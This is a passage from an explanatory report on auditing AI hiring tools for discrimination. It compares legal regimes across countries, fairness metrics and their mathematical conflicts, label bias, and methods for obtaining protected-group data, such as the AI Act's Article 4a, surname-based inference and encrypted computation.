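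Countries differ on more than wording, so lawmakers could not remove the differences by agreeing on one definition. Even if every country adopted the sentence "an employer must not put a group at an unjustified disadvantage", the provider still would not know whether to raise group B's selections from 100 to 128 by giving its members extra points. An Indian public recruiter might regard the extra points as part of equal treatment, while an American court would regard them as new discrimination against the people in group A who lost their places.

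The disagreement is about what the law is for. One purpose is to stop employers from using race, sex or similar traits to judge a person. The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII this way, so it treats a group's results mainly as evidence that someone has used a forbidden trait. *Griggs*, *Bilka-Kaufhaus* and *Essop* serve a wider purpose, which is to remove obstacles that keep a group out and are not needed for the work. South African law, and Indian law for public posts, also aim to undo the effects of a historical order that ranked people by birth. Japan's hiring law gives most weight to the employer's freedom and restricts it in specific ways. Each legal system mixes these purposes, and in the United States people disagree sharply about the mixture under a single statute.

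Some evidence is useful in more than one country. A sound study of whether the tool's scores predict job performance would help an employer under either reading of Title VII, support a claim of justification in Europe, and bear on the South African rule about assessments. The provider's method of correcting a bad result is not transferable in the same way, because a correction that one country requires can be illegal in another.

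### What the auditor has to declare

An auditor of a tool sold in all these places has to name the jurisdiction, the provision (such as section 19 of the Equality Act 2010) and the date they read the law. The date is especially important in the United States at present. The auditor also has to state whether a federal conclusion follows the statute as courts have applied it or the narrower reading of June 2026, because a tool can satisfy the narrower reading and still fail under the courts' reading.

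The audit report should also define the groups being compared in each country. "Group B" might mean women in Japan, Dalits in India and Black applicants in the United States, and a ratio pooled across those countries would not describe a group that any of their laws protects. The report should give a separate figure for each characteristic in each country, list the characteristics the auditor left out, and identify the comparison pool, such as all applicants or only those with the required licence.

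An audit report should state who chose any threshold it uses. If the auditor applies 0.8 in Germany, the report should say whether management or the auditor chose that figure, and that it does not come from German or EU law. The report should also state who judged any disadvantage to be justified. An auditor can examine the employer's evidence that the tool predicts performance, or check that the employer has documented its search for less harmful alternatives. Whether the disadvantage is proportionate remains a legal judgment about a particular job and employer, so a provider that sells to hundreds of employers may be unable to give one answer for all of them.

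Finally, the auditor must disclose whether the tool, or anyone who built it, used protected characteristics to change the results, and if so, at what stage and how. Two versions of the hiring tool might both show a ratio of 0.9, one because the provider removed an irrelevant question and the other because it gave group B a lower pass mark. A buyer in Chicago who saw only the ratio could not tell which version was safe to use.

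## Choosing a fairness measure and seeing what it leaves out

The hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.625 does not reflect whether the applicants could do the job. Most other fairness measures do, so calculating them requires knowing whether each applicant is qualified. Suppose for now that somebody knows this for all 1,400.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 120 |
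| Selected and qualified (true positives, TP) | 320 | 80 |
| Selected but unqualified (false positives, FP) | 80 | 20 |
| Rejected though qualified (false negatives, FN) | 180 | 40 |
| Rejected and unqualified (true negatives, TN) | 420 | 260 |

A group's *base rate*, written p, is the share of the group that has the outcome the tool is meant to predict. Here p is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

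### Four ways to compare groups

The best-known measures use four rates, which the auditor calculates for each group:

- selection rate = (TP + FP) ÷ all applicants
- true positive rate (TPR) = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects
- false positive rate (FPR) = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects
- positive predictive value (PPV) = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of selected applicants who are qualified

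Each measure requires one or two of these rates to be the same in both groups.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate(A) = selection rate(B) | Does the tool select the same share of each group? | 40% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B) | Do qualified people have the same chance in either group? | 64% | 66.7% |
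| Equalised odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | Do qualified people have the same chance in either group, and unqualified people too? | 64% and 16% | 66.7% and 7.1% |
| Predictive parity | PPV(A) = PPV(B) | Are selected people equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from? | 80% | 80% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity exactly. It comes close to equal opportunity, with qualified applicants from group B slightly more likely to get through than those from group A. It fails equalised odds, because an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get through as one from group B. It also fails demographic parity by a wide margin.

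Different people have reason to care about different rows of that table. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the decision-maker, and error rates to the applicants. An employer sees only the people the tool selects, and wants them to be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. A qualified applicant wants to know her chance of being selected.

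Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. Scores are *calibrated* if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. A stricter definition also requires the score to equal that likelihood, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. A careless or hostile provider can meet even the stricter definition. If the provider ignored everything in group B's applications and gave all 400 people a score of 0.3, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for that group, since 30% of them are qualified. A cut-off at 0.5 would then reject all of them. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) compares this kind of manipulation to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and warns that nobody can detect it from the scores and outcomes alone.

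### Measures for individuals

All of these measures describe groups, and an auditor can learn little from a group average about how the tool treated any one person. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives lists individual fairness as the other main technical approach, and notes that its proponents do not intend it to be satisfied at the same time as group fairness.

*Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For any two applicants x and y, the condition is

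D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) is the tool's set of probabilities for selecting or rejecting x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d is how far apart the two applicants are for the purposes of the job. If two applicants differ only in that one has five years' experience and the other has five and a half, d is small, so their chances of selection must be close. The difficulty is d. Somebody has to decide how much a career gap or a degree from an unfamiliar university should count, and that is most of what people disagree about when they disagree about discrimination.

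*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks whether the tool would have made the same decision if the applicant had belonged to the other group. For an applicant from group B with record x, the condition is

P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | x, B) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | x, B)

where Ŷ(A) is the decision the tool would make if the applicant's group were A, and 1 means selection. This involves more than changing "female" to "male" on the form. The auditor needs a causal model of how group membership shapes the rest of the record, for example by making a career break more likely. The auditor changes the group in the model, lets the change work through to everything it affects, and runs the tool on the altered record. The answer is only as good as the causal model, and two competent auditors could draw different ones.

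The counts in the table cannot show whether the hiring tool meets either condition. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) offers a more practical check on how a model reaches its decisions. The method first estimates how much each feature contributed to each decision. A second model then predicts people's groups from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal.

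### Why the group measures cannot all hold

When base rates differ between groups, simple arithmetic usually makes it impossible to satisfy all four group measures, even with a better tool.

Take a group of N applicants, of whom pN are qualified and (1 − p)N are not. The tool selects TPR × pN of the qualified applicants and FPR × (1 − p)N of the others. Among the people it selects, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is therefore

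(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p]

Rearranging this gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about criminal justice software. It gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16 for group A and 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.071 for group B, matching the table.

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. It is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be two and a third times group B's. The provider can close that gap only by making PPV or TPR differ between the groups. If it adjusted the tool so that group B had group A's error rates, the tool would select about 77 qualified and 45 unqualified people from group B. Equalised odds would hold, but group B's PPV would fall to 63%, and the impact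 ratio, at 0.76, would still be below four-fifths. If the provider raised group B's selections to 160 to match group A's selection rate, PPV could not stay at 80%, because 80% of 160 is 128 and group B has only 120 qualified applicants.

The software in Chouldechova's paper was COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cut-off where the label was equally reliable, the error rates had to differ. Unlike in hiring, a false positive here harmed the person being assessed, by wrongly marking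 them as dangerous.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They ask for calibration in the stricter sense, for qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and for unqualified people to do so too. In the hiring example, calibration forces each group's average score to equal its base rate. If qualified people average u and unqualified people average v in both groups, then

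0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5 and 0.3u + 0.7v = 0.3

The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0. Every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0, so the tool has to be perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict by showing that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions across the two groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

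### What the theorem leaves open

The conflict between calibration and balanced errors disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* points out that Chouldechova's version, for yes-or-no decisions, also has an exception for a tool that never selects an unqualified person. If the hiring tool selected nobody unqualified but missed half of the qualified applicants in each group, PPV would be 100%, TPR 50% and FPR zero in both groups. The tool would still fail demographic parity, because it would select 25% of one group and 15% of the other.

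The theorem also does not justify any particular gap. Suppose the tool selected only 50 people from group B, 40 of them qualified. Predictive parity would still hold at 80%, but a qualified applicant from group B would have a 33% chance of selection, against 64% in group A. A provider could not claim that this gap was mathematically unavoidable, because the original tool had the same PPV and selected qualified people from both groups at almost the same rate. The theorem does not determine which measure should give way, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. They add that the result applies to human decision-makers as well as software, so replacing the tool with recruiters would not avoid the problem.

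The most active dispute is about how much the theorem matters if near-equality is good enough. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that scores can approximately meet their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but they did not work out how close these must be in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tried to do so by allowing TPR, FPR and PPV to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many workable combinations when base rates differed by up to ten points, and in some cases twenty. They then examined 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive trait, using data on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. In 29 of them, all the conditions could hold for at least one number of selections.

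The size of the base-rate gap did not alone determine whether a solution existed. Base rates near 50% also made one more likely. Predicting rural and urban pupils' results in a German exam in Ukraine, with a gap of 18 percentage points, had no solution, but predicting Americans' travel times by race, with a gap of nearly 21 points, had solutions when selecting up to 55% of people.

The finding is encouraging but limited, because the program in the experiment already had everyone's outcome when it searched for a group of people that would satisfy the conditions. A hiring tool has to choose before anyone knows the outcomes, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes those choices.

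A tolerance in percentage points also becomes easier to meet as a tool selects fewer people. Halve the hiring tool's selections in both groups, and keep 80% of them qualified:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 200 | 50 | |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| TPR | 32% | 33.3% | 1.3 points |
| FPR | 8% | 3.6% | 4.4 points |
| Selection rate | 20% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |

All three rates that Bell and colleagues consider now differ between the groups by no more than five points. Yet the impact ratio is still 0.625, and an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get through as one from group B. The tolerance therefore needs as much justification as the measure. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with experts and the people affected.

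### Who counts as qualified

So far somebody has known which applicants are qualified. In practice nobody finds this out about the 900 whom the tool rejected.

This affects some measures more than others. If the employer hires everyone the tool selects and judges their work fairly, an auditor can eventually check the PPV of 80%, which is the measure the tool passes. TPR and FPR are harder to check because they also depend on the rejected applicants. Of the 300 people the tool rejected in group B, anywhere from none to all could have been capable, so the group's TPR could range from 100% down to 21%. For group A, the range is 100% to 35%. Without further evidence, an auditor cannot tell which group's qualified applicants fare better.

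Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell note in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that an organisation would often have to accept people at random to learn how those it rejects would have performed, and that a bank is very unlikely to make loans for that purpose. An employer could do this on a small scale by interviewing, or even hiring, a random sample of rejected applicants. A cheaper option is to have trained assessors grade a sample of old applications without being told which group each applicant belongs to, but this would show who the assessors think is qualified, not how applicants would perform in the job.

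The recorded answers, which computer scientists call labels, can also be wrong in a way that favours one group. Suppose assessors wrongly recorded 40 qualified applicants in group B as unqualified, and the tool had rejected all of them. Group B would then have 160 qualified applicants instead of 120, and the tool would have selected 50% of them, against 64% in group A. The audit would have shown group B slightly ahead when it was well behind, and no calculation on the recorded labels would reveal the error.

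Such errors are quite likely if the tool's developers trained it on past outcomes. The label "was hired" reflects the preferences of earlier managers. "Passed probation" has problems too, although it looks more objective. Wachter and colleagues point out that people may fail probation because their colleagues are hostile, and that the record covers only people a manager chose to hire. Even a sound label needs a clear definition. In the hiring platform project that He and colleagues describe, the industry partners asked for transparent criteria for when a candidate counts as qualified, because they could not use the equal opportunity measure without them.

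### Measures that take the past as given

Wachter and colleagues build a broader criticism on this weakness. They call a measure *bias preserving* if a system that reproduced its labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity are bias preserving because a system that makes no errors has an error rate of zero for every group. Demographic parity is not, because a system that perfectly reproduced unequal past outcomes would still give groups unequal outcomes. They count 13 of 20 measures in a 2018 review of the field as bias preserving.

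A perfect version of the hiring tool would select all 500 qualified applicants from group A, all 120 from group B and nobody else. It would pass every measure that compares errors, but its impact ratio would be 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, which is lower than the flawed version's.

A British case from 2020 illustrates the argument. When the pandemic prevented school-leaving exams in England, the exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades that matched each school's past results. It raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, which taught more pupils from ethnic minorities. The algorithm worked when measured by how well it reproduced past results, but a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could not get the grade she deserved.

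Wachter and colleagues argue that bias-preserving measures fit EU law badly. They read the law as aiming to remove inherited disadvantage as well as prevent new discrimination. If an organisation uses a bias-preserving measure to make decisions in a field with a history of inequality, it may give claimants the initial evidence they need and then have to justify the result. For such decisions, they recommend *bias-transforming* measures, which do not assume that the labels are fair and require people to state which inequalities the system may keep. They consider both kinds useful for diagnosis.

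The criticism is strong mainly where the label is doubtful. If "qualified" means holding the nursing licence that the job requires, a tool that accepts the difference in base rates applies a requirement that an employer could probably justify in court. The underlying inequality may lie in who gets to train as a nurse, which the employer's software cannot change. Wachter and colleagues accept much of this. They allow bias-preserving measures where the user can justify the inequality, and they warn that forcing demographic parity on lending could push people into loans they cannot repay and deepen the disadvantage. They mainly want somebody to defend the label before relying on it, and an auditor can reasonably insist on that.

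### Conditional demographic disparity

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by the same three authors, proposes a measure that starts from *demographic disparity*, which exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people a system rejects than of those it selects. Group B makes up 300 of the 900 rejected applicants (33.3%) and 100 of the 500 selected (20%), a disparity of 13.3 percentage points.

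*Conditional demographic disparity* makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some respect R that might justify a difference, such as the job they applied for:

disparity in R = (group's share of those rejected in R) − (group's share of those selected in R)

The auditor calculates this for each value of R and averages the results, weighting each by the number of applicants with that value. A positive result means the group is still at a disadvantage after allowing for R.

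The paper illustrates the method with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. But no department showed a significant bias against women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most people of either sex. In published data for six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After weighting by department, they were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage.

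The measure has several advantages for European cases. It doesn't require a label for who is qualified. Its structure resembles that of the legal inquiry, in which identifying a disadvantage comes before considering what might justify it. It also gives the size of the gap, unlike a test of statistical significance. According to Tech Monitor, Amazon Web Services has built the measure into its bias-detection software, but Russell worked for that company, so the adoption is weak evidence of independent approval.

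The result, however, depends on the choice of R. Conditioning on department clears Berkeley only if applicants chose their departments freely and the university had good reasons for offering few places in the subjects women chose. The two families of measures are also less distinct than their names suggest. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds is itself a conditional measure, with the label as the condition. If a provider chooses past performance ratings as R, the supposedly transforming measure inherits any bias in the ratings. Wachter and colleagues concede that developers may pick favourable conditions, but answer that publishing the conditions would let others object. That would help where somebody outside has the data and the time to do so.

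By design, the measure also leaves the courts to choose the conditions, set the threshold and decide whether a disparity is lawful. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tested it together with demographic parity on three standard datasets, including COMPAS. Their method for reducing bias performed differently on each, and they concluded that whether the result is legally fair depends on the case and the justification offered. Three datasets are too few to establish when the measure works well.

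### Fixing the measure before anyone sees the results

A provider that can choose its measure after seeing the results has little to fear from an audit. The hiring tool already passes predictive parity, and it passes equal opportunity if the tolerance is five points. If it fails on selection rates, the provider can look for a condition. Suppose the applications were for two jobs:

| | Group A | Group B |
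|---|---|---|
| Job 1: selected / applicants | 300 / 500 (60%) | 30 / 50 (60%) |
| Job 2: selected / applicants | 100 / 500 (20%) | 70 / 350 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 400 / 1,000 (40%) | 100 / 400 (25%) |

Within each job, the disparity is zero. That may be a good explanation, as at Berkeley, but not if the provider's own website steered group B's members towards the second job.

If a tool applies a single cut-off to its scores, a client who is free to choose the conditioning variable can always pass a test of conditional demographic disparity by conditioning on the score itself. The tool selects everyone above the cut-off and nobody below it, whichever group they belong to, so the measured disparity is zero. This holds even for a tool that takes points off every application from group B.

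Critics of a tool are similarly free to choose a measure. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the data for two groups differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite list of measures and still violate one that isn't on the list. Each measure compares the groups in one respect, so a finite list always leaves some respects unchecked. This is a good reason never to certify a tool as simply "fair". But a violation may be unimportant if the difference is one that no law covers and no applicant has reason to care about.

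The auditor therefore needs a written choice, with reasons, before anyone calculates the results:

1. State the decision, the stage of hiring, the groups and the legal provision. Say which mistake would do the most harm, and to whom.
2. Decide whether a trustworthy label exists. If so, record who assigned it, how, and what evidence covers the rejected applicants. If not, do not rely on equal opportunity or equalised odds.
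3. Choose one main measure that answers the question in the claim, and explain why the others answer it less well. If it takes past inequality as given, justify that.
4. List any conditions and defend each one. Exclude anything the tool itself produces, and examine closely anything the employer controls.
5. Set the tolerance, and name the people consulted about it.
6. Commit to reporting a fixed set of other measures as well, whatever they show.

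For a British employer using the hiring tool, the main measure might be the selection rate among applicants who meet the job's minimum requirements, because an indirect discrimination claim would probably start there. The plan could add true positive rates from a blind assessment of a random sample of rejected applicants, and positive predictive value (PPV) once the people hired have worked for a year. If the employer asks for a breakdown by job after seeing the first figures, the auditor can add it to the report, but has to state that the employer requested it at that stage.

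## Obtaining data on protected groups

An auditor can compare groups A and B only if somebody knows which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often do not know, and in many countries the law restricts what they may ask. An audit for ethnic discrimination needs data on ethnicity even if the tool does not use it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes a government agency that uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home to look for fraud in student grants. Each of these may correlate with ethnicity, and the agency can find out whether they do only by comparing them with data on ethnicity.

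### Which characteristics an employer may record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, forbids organisations from processing *special categories* of data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Of the six characteristics in the EU's equality directives, van Bekkum counts four as special categories, treating disability as health data. An employer still needs a lawful reason to process data on sex and age, but does not need one of these exceptions.

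This difference affects what auditors test. When He and colleagues tested a monitoring system on InfoJobs's live data, they used only age and gender, because adding ethnicity would have required new data collection and more complex compliance work. A client that proposes an audit by sex alone may have chosen sex because it already holds that data.

One exception to the GDPR's ban is explicit consent, which people must give freely. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body responsible for applying the GDPR consistently, considers free consent unlikely where one side has much more power. A job applicant, for example, may fear that refusing will count against her. He and colleagues conclude that a hiring company generally cannot rely on consent for this purpose. British law has an express exception for monitoring equality of opportunity, so employers there can ask about ethnicity more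 easily.

France is stricter. In 2007 the Constitutional Council held that studies of discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. Researchers usually use facts such as the nationality and birthplace of a person and her parents instead. With such data, an auditor could identify an applicant whose parents were born in Algeria, but not a Black applicant whose family has always lived in Martinique, which is part of France.

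American employers often ask applicants about their race and sex on a page of the application form that they keep separate from the rest. Answering is voluntary, and missing answers were a recurring problem in New York City's compulsory audits.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes hiring tools, to use special categories of data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission now covers employers that use hiring tools as well as the companies that sell them. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk hiring tools must examine their data for bias, but only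 from 2 December 2027.

The processing must be *strictly necessary*. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on the higher standard. Van Bekkum's analysis of the earlier rule, whose conditions Article 4a carries over, uses EU case law to explain the test. A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim, and "strictly" means the organisation must define that aim precisely. A plan "to check for bias" would probably fail, while a plan to compare selection rates by ethnic origin for one type of job over one year, using a random sample, would have a better chance.

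Article 4a also sets six conditions:

| Condition | Consequence for an audit of the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The provider must rule out the substitutes first |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Analysts see codes instead of names |
| Strict, documented access for authorised people only | The provider needs a log of who opened the data |
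| No transfer to other parties, or access by them | The auditor may be unable to see individual records |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The auditor may be unable to return to the records later |
| A written explanation of why the data were strictly necessary | The auditor can examine the provider's reasons |

The ban on access by "other parties" is the most difficult condition for an auditor, and the article does not define the term. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) rephrases the condition as a compliance question and lists auditors among the third parties who must not receive the data. On that reading, an outside auditor could check the provider's totals but not the records behind them. A provider might reply that a contractor who handles data only on the provider's instructions is not another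 party. That description does not fit an independent auditor well, since auditors are supposed to decide what to examine.

It is also unclear whether the article covers a tool's live decisions. For providers of high-risk systems, the permission is tied to their duty to examine training, validation and testing data. He et al., writing before the final text, concluded that neither the old rule nor the proposed one covered a system's output after release. The final wording for deployers refers to biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination and does not mention those datasets, so the employer has a better argument than the provider for checking actual decisions. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the mechanism also assumes that an organisation brings in sensitive data briefly, measures bias and then removes the data. That suits a single audit better than continuing checks on a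 tool that changes every month.

### Asking applicants

The simplest substitute for complete records is a voluntary survey. Its main weakness is that people who respond may differ from those who do not. Suppose that everyone in group A responds, but in group B only 60 of the 100 selected applicants and 140 of the 300 rejected applicants respond. Group B's measured selection rate is then 60 ÷ 200, or 30%, and its impact ratio appears to be 0.75 instead of 0.625.

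An auditor can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the types of people who rarely respond, provided that willingness to answer depends only on facts in the employer's records, such as education. The correction fails if members of a group are less willing to answer because they belong to it, which He and colleagues consider quite possible in practice. They also recommend asking only after applicants know the employer's decision, so that nobody feels pressured to answer. This makes consent more credible, but rejected applicants may be less willing to help, or more willing, and He and colleagues don't settle which.

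### Inferring group from name and address

When nobody has asked, American analysts often estimate race by *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). The method combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on where each group lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 1% of all members of group B and 3% of all members of group A. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group B and 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group A, so the method estimates her chance of belonging to group B as 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.012), or one in three.

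*STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative model, cites research that found a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters. An error rate of that size can hide much of a disparity. If a method put a random 15% of each group in the wrong one, the hiring tool's figures would become:

| Inferred group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 + 60 = 910 | 340 + 15 = 355 | 39.0% |
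| B | 340 + 150 = 490 | 85 + 60 = 145 | 29.6% |

The impact ratio would appear to be 0.76. Real errors are harder to correct because they are not random. The same research found that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. If those people are also selected more often, the method leaves some of group B's most successful members out of the group's count, and the measured gap can grow instead of shrinking. *STRATA* also cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

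The method also needs data that few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that even the US Census Bureau publishes its tables of names by race only for names that appear at least 100 times, and for a limited set of racial categories. For anyone with a rarer name, the estimate relies on address alone. Machine-learning methods that recognise patterns in names need labelled examples for each population, according to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), which examines language models as another option. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can be special-category data under the GDPR, so a European employer that infers ethnicity from names probably needs the same legal basis as one that asks people directly.

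### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are records that software generates to resemble real ones. They appeal to clients because no record describes an actual person. Deloitte and others have presented them as a workable tool for audits.

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested this with data on parole in Georgia and health insurance in New York State. They trained prediction models, measured the racial disparities, and then repeated the measurements on synthetic copies from four generators. Wherever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. In copies from one generator, PrivBayes, outcomes appeared nearly equal whether the true disparity was small or large. Generators tend to smooth out unusual records, which members of minorities are more likely to have.

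An auditor can still use synthetic records to check that software calculates a ratio correctly, but should not use them to measure the ratio itself. The result may also help a provider under Article 4a, as evidence that synthetic data would not be adequate.

### Trusted intermediaries and encrypted computation

Another solution is to give the sensitive answers to someone other than the employer. He and colleagues combine such an intermediary with *secure multi-party computation*, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The intermediary might be a research centre or a non-profit organisation. Their procedure works as follows:

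1. The applicant visits the intermediary's website and may state her ethnicity there.
2. The intermediary converts her answer to a number, say 2 for group B, and draws a random number, say 731. It sends the sum, 733, to the employer, keeps −731 for itself and deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals her group without the other.
3. If an applicant declines, the intermediary creates a dummy pair of numbers, so the employer cannot tell who answered.
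4. Software combines the two sets of numbers in encrypted form with the employer's record of decisions. It releases only group results, such as selection rates.

InfoJobs ran the system on about 1.78 million applications from 688,000 candidates in 46 minutes. In a separate check on invented data, the encrypted results matched ordinary calculations almost exactly. The computation is therefore practical for a large platform. However, InfoJobs acted as the intermediary itself and used ages and genders that candidates had already given, so it is still unknown whether applicants would tell an outside body their ethnicity and whether a regulator would accept their consent. The design also depends on the employer and the intermediary not colluding.

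Encryption leaves an auditor with two difficulties. First, group results can expose individuals when the groups are small. If three people apply for a job, the employer selects one, and the system reports a 100% selection rate for group B, the employer knows that person's group. Second, the auditor cannot trace a result back to the individual answers used to calculate it. They can run the software on test records with a known result and examine the intermediary's procedures, but they cannot pick 50 applicants and confirm that the system recorded their groups correctly.

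A simpler option is for the client to hand over only totals for each group, with random noise added to protect individuals. Zaccour and colleagues found that such totals usually gave reliable results unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to investigate a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. However, the auditor has to rely on the client to count accurately and cannot use totals to investigate causes.

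### Bounding a result when group data are missing

If some applicants' groups remain unknown, the auditor can calculate the range within which the true result must lie. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have no recorded group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all:

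s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose 200 more people applied through the hiring tool without stating their group. Group B's selection rate then lies between 16.7% (100 ÷ 600) and 50% (300 ÷ 600). If group A's rate stays at 40%, the ratio of B's rate to A's lies between 0.42 and 1.25. At the upper end, group B would have the higher selection rate, and group A's impact ratio would be 0.8.

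Holding group A's rate fixed is a strong assumption, because it requires either that none of the 200 applicants whose group is unknown belong to group A, or that those who do were selected at exactly 40%. Group A makes up 1,000 of the 1,400 applicants whose group is known, so it probably accounts for many of the 200 too. With these figures, however, the range is the same if the 200 may belong to either group.

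The assumption can mislead once the auditor uses more information. The employer normally knows whether the tool selected each person, even if it does not know the person's group. Suppose the tool selected 30 of the 200:

| | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's rate held at 40% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Unknown applicants may belong to either group | 0.42 | 0.88 |

In the first row, the tool misses the four-fifths threshold however the unknown applicants are divided between the groups. In the second row, it might meet the threshold. The ratio is highest if the 30 unknown applicants who were selected are all in group B (130 ÷ 430) and the 170 who were rejected are all in group A (400 ÷ 1,170). An auditor who kept group A's rate fixed would wrongly report that the tool definitely fails.

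Census data can narrow such ranges. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) combine a company's records, which might show occupation and savings, with public statistics on occupation and ethnicity. Their method lists the possible ways of joining the two sources and calculates the fairness measure for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true value. The mean of the possible ratios was almost exactly right on average, but in individual cases it differed from the true ratio by around 0.4, enough to make a ratio of 0.625 look like equality. The experiments used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation required grows exponentially as variables are added. Applicants may also differ from the general population. Van Bekkum notes that in the Dutch case behind the student grant example, public statistics on ethnicity by postcode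 were probably not representative of the students concerned.

Missing data can also affect advice on how to correct a tool. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some people's groups from several bias-correction methods and checked whether the audit still recommended the same one. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. But it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the group data and reran the audit with a different random starting point and sample. An auditor should therefore report how much a recommendation varies between reruns before blaming missing data. Missing data could still distort the ratio itself, which the experiment did not test because Tomar always used the complete data to measure results.

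### What the client lets the auditor see

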